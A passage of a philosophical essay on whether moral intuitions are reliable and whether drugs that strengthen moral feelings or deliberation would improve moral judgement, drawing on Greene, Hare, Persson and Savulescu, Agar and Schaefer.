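The evidence for an effect was strong in every group and for both stories. The main weakness is that these figures exclude about 81% of the participants, mostly because they had heard of such dilemmas before or had failed an attention check. But Bago and colleagues still found the effect everywhere when they included everyone. Most participants were young, educated and online, and none came from small hunter-gatherer societies, so it is a little early to call the effect universal.

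The effect of personal force needn't be innate even if it is found everywhere, because children in every country learn not to shove people and are rarely scolded for pulling levers. The effect is also modest. Someone who rates the action 5 when the man falls through the floor might rate it 4 when the bystander pushes him. So if we corrected people's judgements for personal force, many would still object to killing the man.

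They would still object, partly because his death is the means of saving the others. Bago and colleagues found that people in all three groups of countries thought it worse to drop a man in front of the trolley than to divert the trolley towards people on a side track, though neither involves pushing. Many deontologists think it matters morally whether a death is a means or a side effect, so the argument about personal force doesn't answer their main objection.

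Singer doubts that the distinction between means and side effects matters, because of a case that Judith Jarvis Thomson invented. In her version, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if the man on the loop weren't there to stop it. His death is therefore the means of saving them, but most people still think it right to divert the trolley. This is a good reason to doubt that the distinction explains people's intuitions. It doesn't show that the distinction is irrelevant, because people may be wrong about the loop.

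Even if the switch and footbridge cases are morally alike, we still have to decide which intuition to give up. Greene and Singer would keep the switch intuition and conclude that pushing is permissible too. Someone could just as consistently keep the footbridge intuition and conclude that hitting the switch is wrong. Thomson, who had defended hitting the switch for decades, concluded in 2008 that a bystander may not hit it after all.

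Singer thinks that people who accept pushing a man off a footbridge to save others have usually reasoned their way past an emotional reaction. His evidence was that they took longer to answer, but Greene later conceded that this finding was a mistake. Results from Bago and colleagues also make it hard to believe that these people have grasped Sidgwick's axiom that one person's good matters no more than another's. People's ratings of how acceptable the sacrifices were had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.45 with their support for instrumental harm, but only 0.05 to 0.20 with their support for impartial beneficence.

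### What the brain scans add

The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that neuroscience adds nothing to Greene's argument. We learn from questionnaires that personal force sways people, and we decide by moral reflection that it shouldn't, so it doesn't matter which part of the brain is active. If people calculated calmly for an hour and still refused only when the killing involved their own muscles, their judgement would be just as suspect.

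Greene replied that the dual-process account explains why utilitarians don't face the same problem. People who give deontological answers often follow a feeling without knowing what triggers it. People who give utilitarian answers consciously apply a principle, so a hidden trigger is less likely to mislead them.

Peter Königs, who defended and extended Berker's criticism in 2018, thinks this reply fails. Conscious reasoning can also go wrong, even when it is careful, most obviously by leaving something out. If the one person on the side track is your own child, a simple utilitarian calculation gives the same answer as in the original case, but most people would say that it leaves out something important.

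Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell pointed out that Greene still has one advantage. Even deontologists agree that personal force doesn't matter in itself, whereas utilitarians deny that it matters whose child is on the track. So Greene's argument can persuade his opponents, but the example of the child can't persuade utilitarians. Königs accepts this, but he thinks the example still counts against utilitarianism for anybody who isn't already a utilitarian.

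Berker's objection seems right, and it applies to drugs as well. Even if citalopram works by strengthening an emotional reaction, that alone doesn't tell us whether people judge worse when they take it. We would also need to know what the reaction responds to. A drug that made people more upset by pushing someone to their death, but not by dropping them through a trapdoor, would make them worse judges, while one that made them more upset by death in general might not.

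### Problems nobody has had time to learn

In the more recent *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene argues that an intuition can be reliable only if trial and error has shaped it, and he can think of only three ways this happens: through genes, culture and personal experience. When all three have failed to prepare people for a problem, he writes, "it would be a cognitive miracle if we had reliably good moral instincts" about it. He concludes that people should then rely less on automatic feelings and more on conscious reasoning, which he thinks favours certain forms of consequentialism.

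This argument is more favorable to intuition than the others. Greene thinks that people's feelings guide them fairly well when they face everyday temptations to put themselves before their group, such as stealing or breaking a promise. He thinks feelings are a worse guide when groups with different values and interests conflict, or when the problem is new, like climate change. Freiman argues in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* that even a utilitarian should usually follow intuition in personal conduct.

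It isn't always clear which problems are unfamiliar, though. Few people have stood above a runaway trolley, but everyone knows what shoving someone is like. Automatic responses can also work in new situations. A toddler who sees a juggler for the first time will look roughly where the ball is about to fall, because her expectations about moving things are roughly right. If some moral feelings follow principles that are roughly right, they might also work in new cases. But we know much less about these principles than about how people follow a ball, so it is hard to say which feelings would.

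Königs has a different objection, that Greene's advice presupposes an answer to the question it is supposed to settle. We can ask which way of thinking solves a problem only if we agree on what would count as a solution. Nearly everybody agrees that nuclear war would be a disaster. But people who disagree about abortion don't share a goal that they are failing to reach by relying on their feelings. When they reason about it, they are mostly trying to work out what the goals should be.

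Königs also doubts that utilitarianism would solve the problems that Greene has in mind. Rules requiring people to be generous to outsiders and tolerate their customs would do as much to end conflict between groups, but people lack the willingness to follow such rules. Few politicians would be impressed by a plan to reconcile Christians and Muslims by converting them to utilitarianism. Königs thinks that Persson and Savulescu, who start from a similar diagnosis, propose a more sensible remedy, which is to change people's motives.

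He is right that knowing what to do is often not enough. But if sympathy responds as poorly to distant suffering as Persson and Savulescu say, strengthening it without changing what it responds to would help only with the problems for which it already works fairly well. Greene's argument therefore counts against their drug unless reasoning or the drug itself also extended people's sympathy to strangers.

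Critics have also attacked the claim that reasoning favours consequentialism, often using the experiments on deliberation and the CNI model. Greene now accepts that both consequentialist and deontological answers can come to mind quickly. His warning that quick answers are unreliable when a problem is new could still hold without the claim about reasoning. But we should then also be suspicious of "five is more than one" when it comes to mind just as quickly.

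### Feelings that learn from experience

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks Greene and Singer underestimate intuition. On his view, feelings belong to a learning system that people share with other mammals. When something turns out better or worse than expected, the brain adjusts how attractive similar options will feel in future. After years of these adjustments, a person's feelings can reflect far more experience than she could describe. In the same way, a chess master sees a good move without considering most of the bad ones.

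Railton describes a lawyer defending a man accused of murder. She has set out strong evidence in her usual detached style, but she increasingly feels, without being able to say why, that she is losing the jury. She drops her prepared approach, speaks with conviction and wins the case. Greene accepts that intuition can be this clever, but he points out that the lawyer's skill is in reading a jury, and that a prosecutor with the same skill could play on the jurors' racial prejudices and get an innocent man convicted.

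Railton also defends an intuition that others have treated as a clear example of irrationality. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn them, even after running out of reasons. Singer takes this as evidence that people's reasons are usually rationalisations. Railton thinks people may have noticed a real danger even if they can't explain it, because the pair took a terrible risk with their relationship and were lucky that it went well.

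In Railton's version of the footbridge case, a terrorist with a bomb is about to board your bus. You can save everyone on board, including yourself, by pushing an innocent passenger into the terrorist, so that both fall out and die in the explosion. Most people in Railton's informal surveys approved. If people do approve, their feelings don't simply forbid pushing an innocent person to his death. Greene suspects that the pushing still feels bad but that the context makes this feeling easier to override. The case also differs from the footbridge case in several ways at once.

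Greene thinks he and Railton disagree mainly about emphasis. Both accept that learned feelings can go wrong, and Greene gives two conditions that make them reliable. People need good data, meaning enough cases that resemble the ones they will have to judge. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on a frozen lake in Manitoba. People also need good training, meaning feedback that rewards what matters.

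He illustrates the conditions with rats. A hungry rat that learns to press a lever for food may keep pressing when it is full, because the pressing itself has come to feel good. The rat learned from data that no longer fit its situation. In a second case, a rat's favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't taste. The situation never changes, but every meal rewards the rat for eating something that is killing it. More experience of the same kind would strengthen the habit without teaching the rat that the food is harmful.

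In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied expertise, wrote that we should trust an expert's intuition if her environment is predictable and she has had a chance to learn its patterns. In moral life, that probably means that a person has met many similar cases and learned the outcomes soon enough to connect them with what she did.

The doctor who tells comforting lies fails this test. She sees a patient's relief within seconds, but if he later puts off making a will because he thinks he is getting better, his family will discover the harm months afterwards and probably won't tell her. She gets immediate praise for all hundred lies and hardly ever hears about the forty that did damage. After thirty years, this experience will have given her a strong feeling that kind lies are harmless. A nurse who learns when anxious patients want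 company and when they want to be left alone gets much better feedback, because they tell her or turn away.

Feedback is even worse on public questions. Königs points out that people can be wrong about capital punishment for a lifetime without anything showing them their mistake. They do find out whether their friends agree with them. Greene worries that people learn the opinions their group rewards, which would explain why groups with opposite views can feel equally certain. Learning can also help, as when many Americans warmed to same-sex marriage after friends and relatives came out to them, giving them new information about people they already cared about.

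### Intuitions formed by past reasoning

The philosopher Hanno Sauer offers another reply to the debunkers, arguing that intuitions can be educated. A judgement that comes quickly today may be the result of reasoning that someone did years ago. Experienced drivers hardly notice the mirrors and pedals they had to think about as learners, but they still have good reasons for what they do with them. In the same way, a man might read about factory farms and decide, after weeks of arguing with himself, to stop eating meat. Ten years later, he might feel uncomfortable at the sight of a steak because of that earlier reasoning, without having to repeat it.

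If Sauer is right, a drug that strengthened the man's intuitions would partly strengthen the conclusions of his earlier deliberation. This makes Kudlek's argument harder to defend, because she treats stronger intuition as a loss for rational reflection. The time someone takes to answer a dilemma would also be weak evidence of whether reasons shaped the answer.

But education doesn't always work. James, the judge who has rejected his racist upbringing, still feels biased against some defendants. People can also educate themselves badly. Someone who has spent twenty years finding justifications for ignoring beggars will end up ignoring them without needing a justification. Sauer's account gives us a good reason to ask how a person acquired an intuition, but no general reason to trust intuitions.

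### A louder alarm

Suppose a block of flats has 10 small fires and 90 cases of badly burnt toast over several years, and its smoke alarm goes off in 8 of the fires and 18 of the toast incidents. If the landlord fitted a louder siren but kept the same sensor, the alarm would still go off 26 times for the same incidents, and only 8 of those would be fires. To make it more accurate, he would have to fit a sensor that is better at telling fires from burnt toast.

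The louder siren could still be worth having. If residents used to ignore the alarm half of the time and now always leave, they escape 8 fires instead of 4, and evacuate needlessly because of toast 18 times instead of 9. The change is an improvement if escaping a fire does more than about twice as much good as a needless evacuation does harm. The less accurate the alarm, the weaker the case for a louder siren. If the alarm had gone off for all 90 pieces of toast, the landlord would probably do better to keep the old siren.

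A motivational enhancement that doubled a person's horror at harming people would make her more likely to act on that feeling, but it wouldn't by itself make the feeling a better guide to what is wrong. Citalopram seems to have had this kind of effect in the shock experiment, where it raised the price people put on a shock by about the same proportion whoever received it.

Researchers could test whether a drug changes the accuracy of moral intuitions by measuring how much people are swayed by features that nearly everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as personal force. Suppose people rate the acceptability of dropping the man in front of the trolley at 5 and of pushing him at 4. If they rate the two at 4 and 3 after taking a drug, it has made them more averse to harm, but personal force sways them as much as before. If they rate both at 4.5, the drug has removed a bias. Most of the drug studies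 reported only whether people accepted more harm or less, so their results don't show which of these changes occurred.

Careful thought might not protect people from a strong but mistaken intuition. Greene notes that people weigh their quick feelings along with everything else when they deliberate, and that mistaken feelings may dominate the decision if they are strong enough, however long it takes. A strong aversion can also stop a person from learning. If a doctor found it unbearable to give patients bad news, she would never discover that most of them cope with it, so she would miss the experience that might have corrected her aversion.

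Persson and Savulescu could reply that their proposal is for people whose feelings are accurate but too weak, such as a woman who believes she ought to send money abroad but never does. But a man who gives to the appeal with the saddest photograph would probably give that appeal more money if he took a drug that strengthened his moral feelings.

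## Could a utilitarian want people to have stronger intuitions?

A utilitarian can think that an intuition is sometimes mistaken and still want people to have it. A doctor who never tells comforting lies makes the wrong choice for some patients, but her patients can do better overall than if she decided case by case. The philosopher R. M. Hare built a theory of moral thinking on this idea, and Persson and Savulescu use a version of it to defend moral bioenhancement. If they are right, a drug could make people reason less like utilitarians and still produce results that utilitarians want.

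### Hare's two levels

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare distinguishes an intuitive level of moral thinking from a critical level. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they learned as children, such as keeping promises and not hurting anyone, and they feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, a person sets these intuitions aside, looks at the facts of the case and works out which option best satisfies everyone's preferences, counted equally.

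Hare imagines two characters. The archangel knows everything relevant, thinks instantly and has no bias in his own favour, so he can manage without intuitions. The prole has ordinary human weaknesses to an extreme degree and can't think critically at all, so he needs good intuitions. Real people are a bit of both. Like the doctor, they should usually stick to their rules, especially when they would gain from breaking one.

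Critical thinking is still necessary for choosing the principles. Hare would choose the ones that do the most good when people accept them, given what people are like. Critical thinking also settles conflicts between principles. For example, Hare imagines that he has promised his children a picnic in Oxford, but an old friend from Australia turns up for the afternoon and wants to see the colleges. If Hare decides on reflection to postpone the picnic, he will still feel bad about the children, and he thinks a well brought-up person should feel this way.

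On Hare's theory, a good upbringing gives people a horror of pushing strangers off footbridges, because doing so in real life almost never saves anyone. Their horror is therefore no objection to utilitarianism, even if an archangel would push. Someone who accepts this theory wouldn't be alarmed that people on citalopram refuse to push a bit more often, but would ask whether their aversion to harm was too weak for ordinary life before they took the drug.

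The theory also suits medicine, where doctors have little time and a lot of power. In *Moral Thinking and Common Morality*, Campbell (2021) defends combining Hare's two levels with the four principles many medical students learn: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice.

### Persson and Savulescu's version

In passages that Kudlek quotes, Persson and Savulescu also describe two levels of moral principles. The ground level contains true consequentialist principles about universal beneficence and justice. The level above it contains "literally false commonsensical principles", which people should endorse because doing so has good consequences. Persson and Savulescu suggest that commonsense morality may lie so deep in human nature that people will do the most good by living by something close to it, revised somewhat to fit the ground level better.

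Their theory isn't purely utilitarian, because its ground level includes justice. But a strict utilitarian could use the same structure without justice, which is why Kudlek thinks indirect utilitarians may have good reason to support moral bioenhancement.

Persson and Savulescu give another reason to want a strong aversion to harm: harming people is much easier than helping them. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd and kill several people, but hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save that many lives single-handedly, because the lives must already be in danger and the person must be able to remove the danger. So an angry driver's reluctance to hurt people could prevent deaths on any day, while it will almost never stop him from saving five people.

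### When does harming one person to save five pay?

Suppose someone thinks that harming one person will save five, and is right with probability p. If she is right, five people live and one dies, which is a net gain of four lives. If she is wrong, one person dies for nothing. Each such harm also makes people trust each other less, and c is the cost of this lost trust, measured in lives. On average, harming the person gains

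4p − (1 − p) − c = 5p − (1 + c)

so it pays only if p is greater than (1 + c) ÷ 5. If lost trust costs nothing, p has to be above 0.2. If it costs as much as two deaths, p has to be above 0.6. If c is 4 or more, harming never pays, even for someone who is certain to be right.

In the footbridge case, the stranger's body is certain to stop the trolley, so p is 1. A utilitarian who thinks c is 2 should therefore push in the story but refuse in any real situation where she is only 50% sure that pushing would work. It would be hard to train someone to react in exactly these two ways. People who refuse in the story may be applying a habit that works well outside it.

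Suppose a hundred people each face such a decision, and each thinks that harming one person will save five. Twenty of the cases are clear, and people are right in 90% of them. The other eighty are doubtful, and people are right in only 15%. The table gives the net lives gained if everyone goes ahead.

| | Cases | Lost trust costs nothing | Lost trust costs two lives per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 20 | +70 | +30 |
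| Doubtful cases | 80 | −20 | −180 |
| All cases | 100 | +50 | −150 |

If lost trust causes no deaths, people who always go ahead do fairly well, and a drug that made them always refuse would lead to 50 more deaths. If lost trust causes two deaths per harm, the same drug would save 150 lives. A milder drug that made people refuse only in the doubtful cases would do even better, because it would keep the gain of 30 lives from the clear ones.

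But if people already refuse in the doubtful cases, the mild drug changes nothing, and the strong one loses 30 lives. So the argument supports strengthening people's aversion to harm only if that aversion is currently too weak. In most real situations, ordinary people are already very reluctant to kill a stranger for the greater good, so the gain there would probably be small. The gain might come mainly from preventing the harms people do out of anger or greed.

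The mild drug also works only if people feel surest when they are most likely to be right. A terrorist is often completely sure that his bomb will save more people than it kills. If the drug made everybody a little more hesitant, it might stop a careful person who had good evidence and some doubts, but not the terrorist.

### Why an intuition might have to be strong

A utilitarian could ask why people need a strong feeling when they could include lost trust in the calculation. Freiman answers that one person's behaviour usually has no noticeable effect on how much people trust each other.

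Freiman gives the example of a taxi driver whose passenger runs off without paying. The driver could spend hours at a police station over a $20 fare, but a utilitarian driver would do more good by working those hours and giving the money to charity. Her decision alone won't change what passengers expect, but if every driver reasons this way, passengers will learn that they can ride for free. Freiman thinks passengers pay partly because they know that many drivers would be angry enough to chase them, even at a loss.

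He applies the same reasoning to the trolley problem. Everyone benefits from being able to trust that a stranger won't push them onto the track to save others. One secret push would hardly reduce that trust, so someone who calculates may treat c as zero and push whenever p is above 0.2. If enough people did this, they would destroy the trust that each had left out of the calculation.

Freiman's calculation is a little hasty. A single harm may have only a tiny chance of destroying people's trust, but the loss would be enormous. If one harm in a thousand set off a panic that killed 2,000 people, the expected loss would be two lives per harm, and a careful utilitarian would include it. Still, people facing an approaching trolley would rarely calculate this carefully, and they would be tempted to leave out a loss they couldn't see.

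The feeling also has to be hard to override. Freiman borrows an example from Greene in which Art wants his accomplice Bud to keep quiet, so he programs a robot to attack Bud if Bud confesses. The threat works only if nobody can stop the robot. If Art could switch it off, Bud would expect him to, because attacking Bud after he has confessed gains Art nothing. Likewise, a driver who sees her anger as a rule of thumb will drop it whenever it isn't useful. Freiman concludes that utilitarians should want people to accept some intuitions as correct, and not just as useful, at least in personal conduct. He would keep utilitarian reasoning for disputes about institutions.

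This is probably the best utilitarian argument for strengthening intuitions, because it depends on their strength as well as their accuracy. But it creates a difficulty for Persson and Savulescu similar to one Bernard Williams raised against Hare. Persson and Savulescu want people to reason about which moral principles are sound. Someone who does this well may discover that her own principles are the "literally false" ones, and she would then have a way to switch the robot off.

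A drug might help a utilitarian keep an intuition she disagrees with, because it acts on the feeling whatever she believes. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) say they are convinced that we are just as responsible for what we let happen as for what we do, yet find it hard to stop feeling otherwise. If feelings can persist like this despite contrary beliefs, a utilitarian on the drug might go on being horrified by pushing people. That persistence would be a problem, though, whenever she needed to get rid of a feeling.

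Feelings also have to be widely shared to sustain trust. Freiman suggests that passengers predict a driver's anger by imagining how they would feel in the driver's place, which works because nearly everybody gets angry at cheats. He compares commonsense morality to English, which has many arbitrary rules but is more useful than Esperanto because so many people speak it. A drug that only some people took would make strangers harder to predict, even if it improved the feelings of those who took it. This is a stronger objection to weakening ordinary intuitions than to strengthening them, since others would probably still correctly predict that someone with a stronger horror of pushing won't push.

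### Rare emergencies and distant people

The threshold for p falls as more lives are at stake. Harming one person to try to save n people does more good than harm in expectation when p is above (1 + c) ÷ n. If c is 2 and a thousand lives are at stake, p only has to be above 0.003. But people's horror at killing doesn't shrink as the number of people they could save goes up.

An official deciding whether to approve a vaccine early in an epidemic might expect it to kill ten people through side effects and prevent 10,000 deaths. If a drug had doubled her horror at causing death, she might ask for another three months of trials while thousands died of the disease. Persson and Savulescu worry most about catastrophes, so they can't dismiss such cases as too rare to matter.

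A utilitarian should be nervous about the low threshold too. Suppose a hundred people each kill one person because they see a 1% chance of saving a thousand. If they are right about the chance, they save a net 700 lives on average, after subtracting 200 for the effects of lost trust. If the chance is really 0.1%, they lose a net 200. Hardly anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, especially in an emergency. It might therefore be best for individuals to have a strong aversion to causing harm and for institutions, which have time to check the estimates, to make the exceptions. But the people who run the institutions would have to set the aversion aside, and a drug that everybody took would make this harder for them as well.

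The defence is much weaker for people far away. The risk of mistakes and the loss of trust are reasons not to harm people, but they don't justify failing to help strangers. In *Is moral bioenhancement dangerous?*, the philosopher Nicholas Drake imagines a parent with $160,000 whose child has places at MIT, which costs $40,000 a year, and Penn State, which costs $30,000. Choosing Penn State would save $40,000 over four years, enough to vaccinate 2,815 children in sub-Saharan Africa against diseases such as polio and measles, at $14.21 a child. The parent chooses MIT, and most people would think this normal.

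A follower of Hare can defend some of this partiality, because parents know what their own children need and children do better with parents who love them especially. But it's hard to believe that the best rule would allow as much partiality as the parent in Drake's example shows. If a drug strengthened the feeling behind her choice, she would be even less likely to think about the 2,815.

In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu agree with their critics Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan that simply boosting altruism can lead to poor moral decisions. They say that no biomedical way of making people's concern less partial is in sight. But they think many people also have too little concern in general, and that education alone may not cure this, just as it doesn't make a psychopath care.

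Buchanan and Powell suspect that the drug would make things worse, because altruism evolved in groups that were fighting each other, so enhancing it could also increase hostility to outsiders. Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, answer that altruism can last without conflict even if it needed conflict to evolve. People can choose to imagine a stranger's pain, which tends to make them want to relieve it. Persson and Savulescu add that a drug could in principle weaken hostility, so that it took a more serious threat to set it off. Even so, they don't expect any treatment to make concern for strangers as strong as concern for family.

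These answers are reasonable, but they rely mostly on things other than stronger sympathy to widen people's concern. On this account, the parent choosing between universities needs to think about the children in Africa before a stronger capacity for sympathy can do much to help those children.

### Agar's opposite worry

Nicholas Agar fears that enhancement could make people too utilitarian. In *Moral Bioenhancement and the Utilitarian Catastrophe*, he starts from the claim that a drug will probably strengthen one input to moral judgement, such as empathy or reasoning, and leave the others largely unchanged. He contrasts this with sustained moral reflection, which tends to improve the inputs together.

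Agar (2015), in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, accepts that a treatment could in theory give everyone the moral outlook of an environmentalist like Rachel Carson, but he doesn't expect anyone to find a pill that directly produces better judgements.

One of Agar's examples, which Drake discusses, is a mother who steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it on eBay to pay for her child's education. She loves her child enormously but gives other people's needs too little weight. She is an extreme version of the partial parent Kudlek worries about, so too much utilitarianism isn't Agar's only worry.

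His worry about utilitarianism depends on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what she can't do. Critics often say that utilitarianism makes repugnant demands. One reply is that people couldn't bring themselves to meet the worst of these demands, so they have no duty to meet them.

Agar describes Angela, who could test an HIV therapy on her own child. The experiment would be terrible for the child but could help a great many people with HIV. Angela loves her child and can't do it, so a utilitarian can say that she does nothing wrong by refusing. Agar then imagines a "moral beta-blocker". Some musicians take beta-blockers to stop their hands from shaking on stage, and the moral version would calm the feelings that stop people from doing what their moral theory demands. If Angela could take it, she could carry out the experiment and would lose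 her excuse.

Agar's remedy is to treat utilitarianism as a morality for human beings as they are. Its requirements would then depend on what normal people can do, not on what they could do after a drug removed their normal feelings. Angela would have no duty to take the beta-blocker, or to carry out the experiment if she had already taken it.

### Does the remedy work?

New equipment usually creates new duties. A firefighter with breathing apparatus may have to enter a burning building that a passer-by is allowed to stay out of, and she can't excuse herself by saying that unaided human lungs can't cope with smoke. We would need a reason to treat a drug differently.

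Persson and Savulescu can hardly accept the remedy, because their argument for enhancement supports the opposite. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, they argue that if a person ought to do something, she ought to use any available means of making it easier, unless the means is unsafe or too costly. If no suitable means exists yet, she may have a duty to help develop one. They are thinking of people who should help the poor but find it hard, but the same argument would apply to Angela if she ought to carry out the experiment.

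The remedy would also excuse too much. People as they are find it very hard to give up a large part of their income for strangers. If this determined what morality could require of them, the parent who chose MIT would have nothing to reconsider. Persson and Savulescu, by contrast, think that people as they are can't deal with climate change or global poverty, and that this is a reason to change them.

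Angela is also probably able to do it. In 1953 Jonas Salk injected his wife and three sons with his new polio vaccine. His decision was much easier than Angela's because he expected the vaccine to be safe, but it shows that a loving parent can experiment on his own children. If Angela could do it with enough effort, the principle that "ought" implies "can" wouldn't excuse her, even without the drug.

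A better utilitarian reply is to judge the beta-blocker by all its effects. Angela will be a parent for many years after the experiment, and a drug that dulled her love would harm her child every day. If other parents took it too, children would live with the fear that their parents might use them. The therapy could probably be tested on adult volunteers a little later, so using her child would only bring the results sooner. These harms could make it wrong to take the drug, even on the principle that people should use suitable means to do what they ought.

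This reply doesn't cover every case. If the drug wore off in an afternoon, nobody else found out, and there was no other way to save a million people, a direct utilitarian would have to say that Angela should do it. Agar finds this conclusion repugnant, and most people would agree. But Drake objects that Agar can't defend normal moral judgement by appealing to the strong intuitions of normal people, because Persson and Savulescu question whether those intuitions are reliable. Hare would add that parents should be horrified by the idea, but that their horror shows how they ought to feel in ordinary life, not what an archangel would decide.

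Persson and Savulescu can also reply that their enhancement is nothing like a beta-blocker. They want to strengthen sympathy and the sense of justice. A woman with more sympathy would probably find it harder to hurt her child, and using a child like this would strike most people as deeply unjust. They leave open whether people may favour their own families, so they aren't committed to saying that Angela should treat her child like any other. Beta-blockers also don't seem to do what the name Agar gives them suggests, since people who took one in the small propranolol experiment became less willing to accept harm.

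Agar's claim that enhancement would be piecemeal fits the evidence better. Citalopram, for example, seems to make people more reluctant to hurt others but less inclined to punish unfairness. His further claim that uneven changes make judgement worse is harder to accept. Drake points out that women have more empathy than men on average, and cites research that attributes men's lower charitable giving to this difference. A drug that raised the average man's empathy to the average woman's would change only one input to his moral judgement, yet nobody thinks women's greater empathy makes them fanatics. Drake also cites Archbishop Desmond Tutu, whose extraordinary empathy extended even to the white guards and officers of apartheid South Africa. Agar overstates his case by calling moral worsening almost inevitable, though he is probably right that changing one feeling at a time is risky.

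### Too little utilitarian judgement, or too much?

Kudlek mainly fears drugs that strengthen feelings, and the moral beta-blocker weakens them, so the two worries could both be justified, each for different drugs. One drug could also raise both worries. If it made people feel equally strongly about everyone, they might give far more to strangers, as utilitarians want, but Angela might start to see her child as one patient among millions. If it also strengthened her horror at causing pain, she would give more and still refuse to do the experiment.

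Whether too much or too little confidence in utilitarian reasoning does more harm depends on the kind of decision. When someone is thinking of killing one person to save several, too much confidence can be disastrous, because people misjudge the odds and lose each other's trust. Too little confidence leads to deaths only in the rare cases where the reasoning would have been right. With spare money, giving too much to strangers may leave a person's own family a little worse off, but giving nothing may leave thousands of children unvaccinated. A utilitarian choosing between drugs for a whole population would have to remember that nearly everyone decides how to spend money every week, while hardly anyone ever has to decide whether to kill somebody.

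## Would it be better to enhance deliberation?

If the parent who chose MIT had reasoned more carefully and known what vaccines cost, she might have thought about the children she could have helped to vaccinate. Several philosophers therefore want to improve how people deliberate. They think this would lead to better judgements, though they don't promise that it would make anyone more utilitarian, and the experiments suggest that it would hardly change people's answers to dilemmas.

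Harris argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that the only reliable methods of moral enhancement are upbringing, education and general cognitive enhancement. Parents teach children to imagine having their own actions done to them. Education teaches people about cause and effect, including that not acting can determine an outcome as surely as acting. His main example is racism, which he thinks education, public disapproval and legislation have dramatically reduced in the last hundred years without drugs.

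The example is a better argument for schools and laws than for cognitive enhancement. A law against discrimination changes what people can do without being punished, whether or not they think more clearly. Many clever, well-educated people have also been racists.

### Improving the process

Schaefer's argument in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement* (2015) depends less on the historical record. Direct moral enhancement aims to give people the beliefs, motives or behaviour that the enhancer thinks are right. Indirect moral enhancement aims to make people more likely to reach correct moral views, without specifying what those views are. A government would be attempting direct enhancement if it gave citizens a drug to make them more altruistic, and indirect enhancement if the drug were meant to help them spot contradictions in their own opinions.

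Schaefer borrows from John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech to argue against large-scale direct enhancement. The people who run such a programme can be wrong about morality, and it would leave fewer people who disagree and might correct them. A government in 1850 that could strengthen its citizens' moral feelings would have chosen the feelings it approved of, and its citizens might have taken longer to question slavery or to give women the vote. Schaefer also thinks it matters that people reach their views through their own reasoning. He considers it worse to get a moral outlook from another person's will than from nature.

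Persson and Savulescu could reply that hardly anyone objects to altruism or justice. Schaefer answers that the agreement disappears once we ask for details. Someone would have to decide what justice is, how much altruism morality demands and which should take priority when they conflict. Persson and Savulescu could also say that a morally stagnant society is better than an extinct one. Schaefer responds with Mill's example of Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor who persecuted Christians because he thought society would fall apart without religious unity. A society that could no longer correct its moral mistakes might avoid one catastrophe but not the next. Schaefer admits that this argument may not be decisive if humanity couldn't survive without direct enhancement.

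His distinction depends partly on what the enhancer intends, so, oddly, the same drug can count as direct enhancement in one country but not in another. Suppose two health ministries fund the same reasoning drug, one because it wants its citizens to reason better and the other because people on the drug give more to charity. Only the second is attempting direct enhancement, although citizens of both countries end up with the same opinions. The distinction works better as advice about choosing drugs. The ministry that wants more donations would switch to any pill that raised them further, whatever that pill did to people's thinking.

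### Six capacities

In *Procedural Moral Enhancement* (2016, in print 2019), Schaefer and Savulescu work out in more detail what an enhancer should improve. They start from an early paper by the political philosopher John Rawls, who wanted to identify competent moral judges without looking at their verdicts, because picking judges by whether they reached the right answers would require already knowing those answers. Similarly, a football league can test a referee's eyesight and knowledge of the rules without asking which team he would favour.

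| Capacity | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical competence | Drawing valid conclusions and spotting contradictions | Noticing that you want to punish every corrupt politician except your favourite |
| Conceptual understanding | Knowing what a moral idea means and what it covers | Working out whether switching off a ventilator counts as killing |
| Empirical competence | Remembering and assessing the facts | Finding out whether a senator really took a bribe |
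| Openness | Being willing to change your mind | Giving up a view after hearing an objection you can't answer |
| Empathetic understanding | Imagining what other people go through | Imagining what torture is like before deciding whether it is ever justified |
| Bias avoidance | Leaving out irrelevant factors | Noticing that the wording of a question changed your answer |

People who disagree about the footbridge case can agree that all six are useful. A utilitarian needs accurate facts about consequences, and a deontologist needs to know what counts as a promise or a killing. Schaefer and Savulescu leave out sympathy because it includes a wish to relieve suffering, which already expresses a moral view. Empathy, as they use the word, means only understanding what someone else feels.

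Bias is harder to define neutrally. To call something a bias, we have to decide that it is morally irrelevant, and people disagree, for example, about whether it is a bias to care more about fellow citizens. Schaefer and Savulescu suggest that we could count a factor as a bias only if the person herself thinks it shouldn't matter. A committed racist would then not be biased, which sounds absurd, but Schaefer and Savulescu think such people are fairly rare, and that most racism now comes from people who reject racism but are still influenced by it. This is a reasonable compromise, because although it assumes something about morality, it assumes much less than a programme that had to settle how much altruism people should feel.

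### Good reasoning from bad premises

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help his friend Jim escape from slavery, because Jim "belongs" to someone else. He intends to turn Jim in but can't bring himself to do it. If he had been more logical and more willing to act on his principles, he might have sent Jim back. Schaefer and Savulescu call this the "garbage in, garbage out" objection, because good reasoning from bad premises can lead to bad conclusions.

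They reply that the other capacities would have helped. Huck could have learned that racist claims about natural inferiority were false, and imagined more fully what Jim would suffer as a slave. This is convincing in Huck's case, and it means an enhancer should be wary of improving logic alone.

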